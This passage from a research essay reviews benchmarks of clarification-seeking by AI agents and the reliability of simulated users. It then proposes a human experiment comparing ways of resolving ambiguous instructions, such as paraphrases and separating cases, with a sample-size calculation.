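| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested slightly newer models on 516 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning "the shirt I bought last week" when the user had bought several. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and asked every necessary question, so lucky guesses didn't count. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 41.8%. GPT-5.5 finished 78.1% of the tasks when it had the missing information from the start and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to help. Some agents asked several questions in one message and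 then mixed up the answers. An assistant that shows Ana's and Ben's emails together could make the same mistake.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-v4 and GLM-5.3 in four tools. Each of its 48 tasks had seven versions: one complete, and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Average success fell from 76.5% to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous. When a constraint was missing, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated rule every time. They seldom asked about constraints, perhaps because nothing in the request suggested that a rule existed.

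Agents in this study got no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version. This raised the estimate for ambiguous goals from 25.0% to 31.6%. But the calculation assumes that any question recovers all the missing information, so it treats good and poor questions the same.

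### The missing score for separating cases

None of these benchmarks checks whether a case shown to the user separates the rival readings. Other recent benchmarks don't check this either. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) scores only whether the agent asks, and *DelegationBench* (2026) accepts any valid question without checking that it is adequate. *ABISS* (2026) has several models vote on whether a question is relevant. *HAS-Bench* (2026) scores clarification quality, but only in conversations where the agent sought clarification. UnderspecBench and the paired tasks by Liu and colleagues mainly judge what the agent did.

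Some benchmarks might penalise a good separating case. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user answers only if the assistant's question means much the same as a stored one, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". Suppose the stored question is "Do you mean unanswered emails or neglected clients?" An assistant that asks whether to archive Ana's message from yesterday could get "irrelevant", even if the answer would settle the point. The simulated user in HiL-Bench also compares questions with stored ones, but it has several phrasings and a description of the blocker to go by. HiL-Bench excludes blockers whose answer an agent could guess or find by search, which probably rules out many instructions with only two or three readings, where separating cases should work best.

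A benchmark could score each case by dividing its value by the value of learning the right reading. For the archiving instruction, learning the right reading is worth 3.2 under the earlier loss table. Ana's case is worth 3.0, so it scores 94%, and Ben's is worth 1.2, so it scores 38%. An email that would be archived under every reading scores 0, however clearly the assistant describes it. To calculate these scores, the benchmark's designers would have to write each reading as a program and specify its probability and the loss from each mistake. They would also have to check whether the assistant's own list includes the intended reading, because a case can perfectly separate two readings that are both wrong.

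### Why simulated users may give the wrong answer

Most of these benchmarks use simulated users, which make large tests cheap and easy to repeat. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had yet compared simulated and real users directly, but two larger comparisons followed in 2026.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give more information at once and were more cooperative. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator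 more lifelike in some respects but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it does with real people, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among real users, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulations matched the second group less well.

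The main worry with separating cases is that a simulated user may never misread one. Its prompt contains the hidden intention, which it can apply to Ana's dates without getting distracted. Chen and colleagues judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) incorrect and took this as a sign of reliability. But the students who answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates were wrong 11.5% of the time. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that simulated participants answer more accurately than people, and that simulated searchers and pupils seem to know too much for their roles.

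Simulated users who answer perfectly could reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose they answer 100% of separating cases and 95% of paraphrases correctly, while people manage 88% and 92%. Cases do better by five percentage points in the simulation, but paraphrases do better by four with people. The simulation could also be biased towards paraphrases. If the prompt states the hidden intention as "archive mail from clients I haven't written to", a simulated user can pick the right paraphrase by matching the words, but a real user may have no such sentence in mind.

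Adding mistakes to the simulation helps only if they resemble people's mistakes. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to save effort, make vague requests and occasionally get dates wrong. Random slips like these might affect every kind of question about equally. This comparison depends more on whether people confuse "you last wrote to her" with "she last wrote to you", and how often they choose a paraphrase without foreseeing its consequences.

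Checks on simulators can miss bias too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as forgetting requirements or approving broken work. Four existing sets of checks each caught at most six. None detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, a fault that would spoil a comparison of methods. The researchers' own set caught all ten, but it hasn't been tested on faults they didn't plan for.

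A simulated user judging the final result may also accept answers that people would reject. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared verdicts from people and a simulated user on 89 conversations. The verdicts agreed on 72, but the simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 final answers that people rejected.

Simulated users are still useful for finding assistants that never ask, cases that don't separate the readings, and questions that draw out no information. M R and colleagues audited their simulator's replies and found that only 1% to 3% of the details it stated were unprompted, so their assistant had obtained most of its information by asking. But researchers have to test people to learn which kind of question works best for them.

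### An experiment to answer the question

The experiment would give the same instructions to six groups of people, each with an assistant that handles unclear instructions differently. For the archiving instruction, the assistants might respond as follows.

| Method | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | "Done." |
| Stated assumption | "I archived client emails over 30 days old that you hadn't answered." |
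| Plain question | "What do you mean by 'haven't replied to'?" |
| Paraphrases | "Do you mean emails you haven't answered, clients you haven't written to, or threads that have gone quiet?" |
| Random example | "Clara wrote two months ago and you never answered. Should her email go to the archive?" |
| Separating case | "Ana wrote yesterday, but you last wrote to her 40 days ago. Should her email go to the archive?" |

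Each user could send at most two replies, whether to answer a question or correct a mistake. All six assistants would use the same model. The same program would decide which instructions call for a question, so that no method gains by asking more often. Some instructions should be clear, to measure how much each method burdens users when the program calls for an unnecessary question.

Comparing a separating case with a random example helps show why the separating case works, if it does. Both ask the user to judge one concrete email. If they do equally well, the benefit probably comes from making users think about a real situation, and the assistant needn't search for a case that separates the readings. If the separating case does better, the separation itself matters. Some random examples will separate the readings by chance, so the researchers should record which ones do. The comparison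 with paraphrases matters most to a developer, because paraphrases are much easier to produce.

In the first round, the researchers would supply the candidate readings, including the right one, to isolate the effect of the question's format. In the second, each assistant would find its own readings, which tests the whole procedure. A method could win the first round and lose the second if, for example, open questions reveal missing readings that the separating cases don't cover.

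### Recording what users want

To score the results, the researchers must know each user's intention before the assistant says anything. If they assign one, as in TiCoder's study, they have a clear standard but learn little about users who haven't fully worked out what they want. Asking participants to write down a rule gives them practice at putting their intention into words, which may help them choose a paraphrase. Asking them to sort sample emails gives them practice at judging cases, which may help with examples.

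A fair design could use both ways of recording what participants want. A week before the test, half of them would sort emails from a sample mailbox, and the other half would explain to an interviewer how they want that mailbox handled. The researchers would then show everyone the fixed instruction, exclude anyone who says they would never have given it, and randomly assign the rest to methods. If separating cases perform best only among people who sorted emails, the recording method is probably the reason.

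Finally, a program would compare the archived mailbox with the recorded intention, using emails that no assistant had shown. It should report the share of tasks handled correctly and the total loss.

### How many tasks it would take

Suppose 70% of results match the user's intention with paraphrases, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 80% with separating cases. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of tasks for each method is

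n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 294.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and 0.75 is the average of the two success rates. Testing six methods takes 6 × 294 = 1,764 tasks with ambiguous instructions, plus those with clear instructions. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 tasks per method.

If the researchers plan three main comparisons, each one adds to the risk of getting a false result by chance. Dividing the 5% risk among the three raises the number of tasks needed to about 392 per method. The researchers can then treat the other comparisons as suggestions for later studies.

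The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but five tasks done by one person are not, because a careful reader will tend to do well on all of them. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many tasks, which means 412 per method instead of 294, or about 83 people doing five each. The researchers also need to vary the instructions, because testing only the archiving instruction, even on hundreds of people, would show little about instructions for calendars or expense rules.

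A higher success rate still has to be worth the extra effort. If separating cases match the intention 80% of the time and take 25 seconds, while paraphrases match it 78% of the time and take 10 seconds, paraphrases are better for sorting newsletters, but the extra 15 seconds would be worthwhile before deleting client records.

### What to check later

A user's answer about Ana is useful only if the assistant can use it to decide what to do with emails from other people. A week later, the researchers could show each participant ten new emails and compare their choices with the rule the assistant inferred. Some emails should closely resemble Ana's, and others should test the same reading in a different way, such as an automatic notice from a client the user stopped dealing with months ago. If the rule predicts participants' choices for the first kind but not the second, the assistant has learned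 how to handle messages like Ana's but not the general rule.

The researchers should also repeat a few of the original questions, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If participants repeat their earlier answers only 90% of the time, a rule that predicts 88% of their choices is about as accurate as anyone could expect. When someone changes an answer, the researchers can use a short interview to find out whether they misread the case the first time or have since changed their mind.

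Users' habits may change over time. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people adapt their requests to the system they are using, and that simulated users may adapt differently. Someone who often sees separating cases may start to write clearer instructions, or may write less because the assistant will ask anyway. They may also start to answer without reading. To detect careless answers, the researchers could follow people for several weeks and occasionally include a case with an obvious answer, such as whether to archive an urgent complaint that arrived that morning. A growing number of wrong answers to these cases would mean that the assistant is asking too often.
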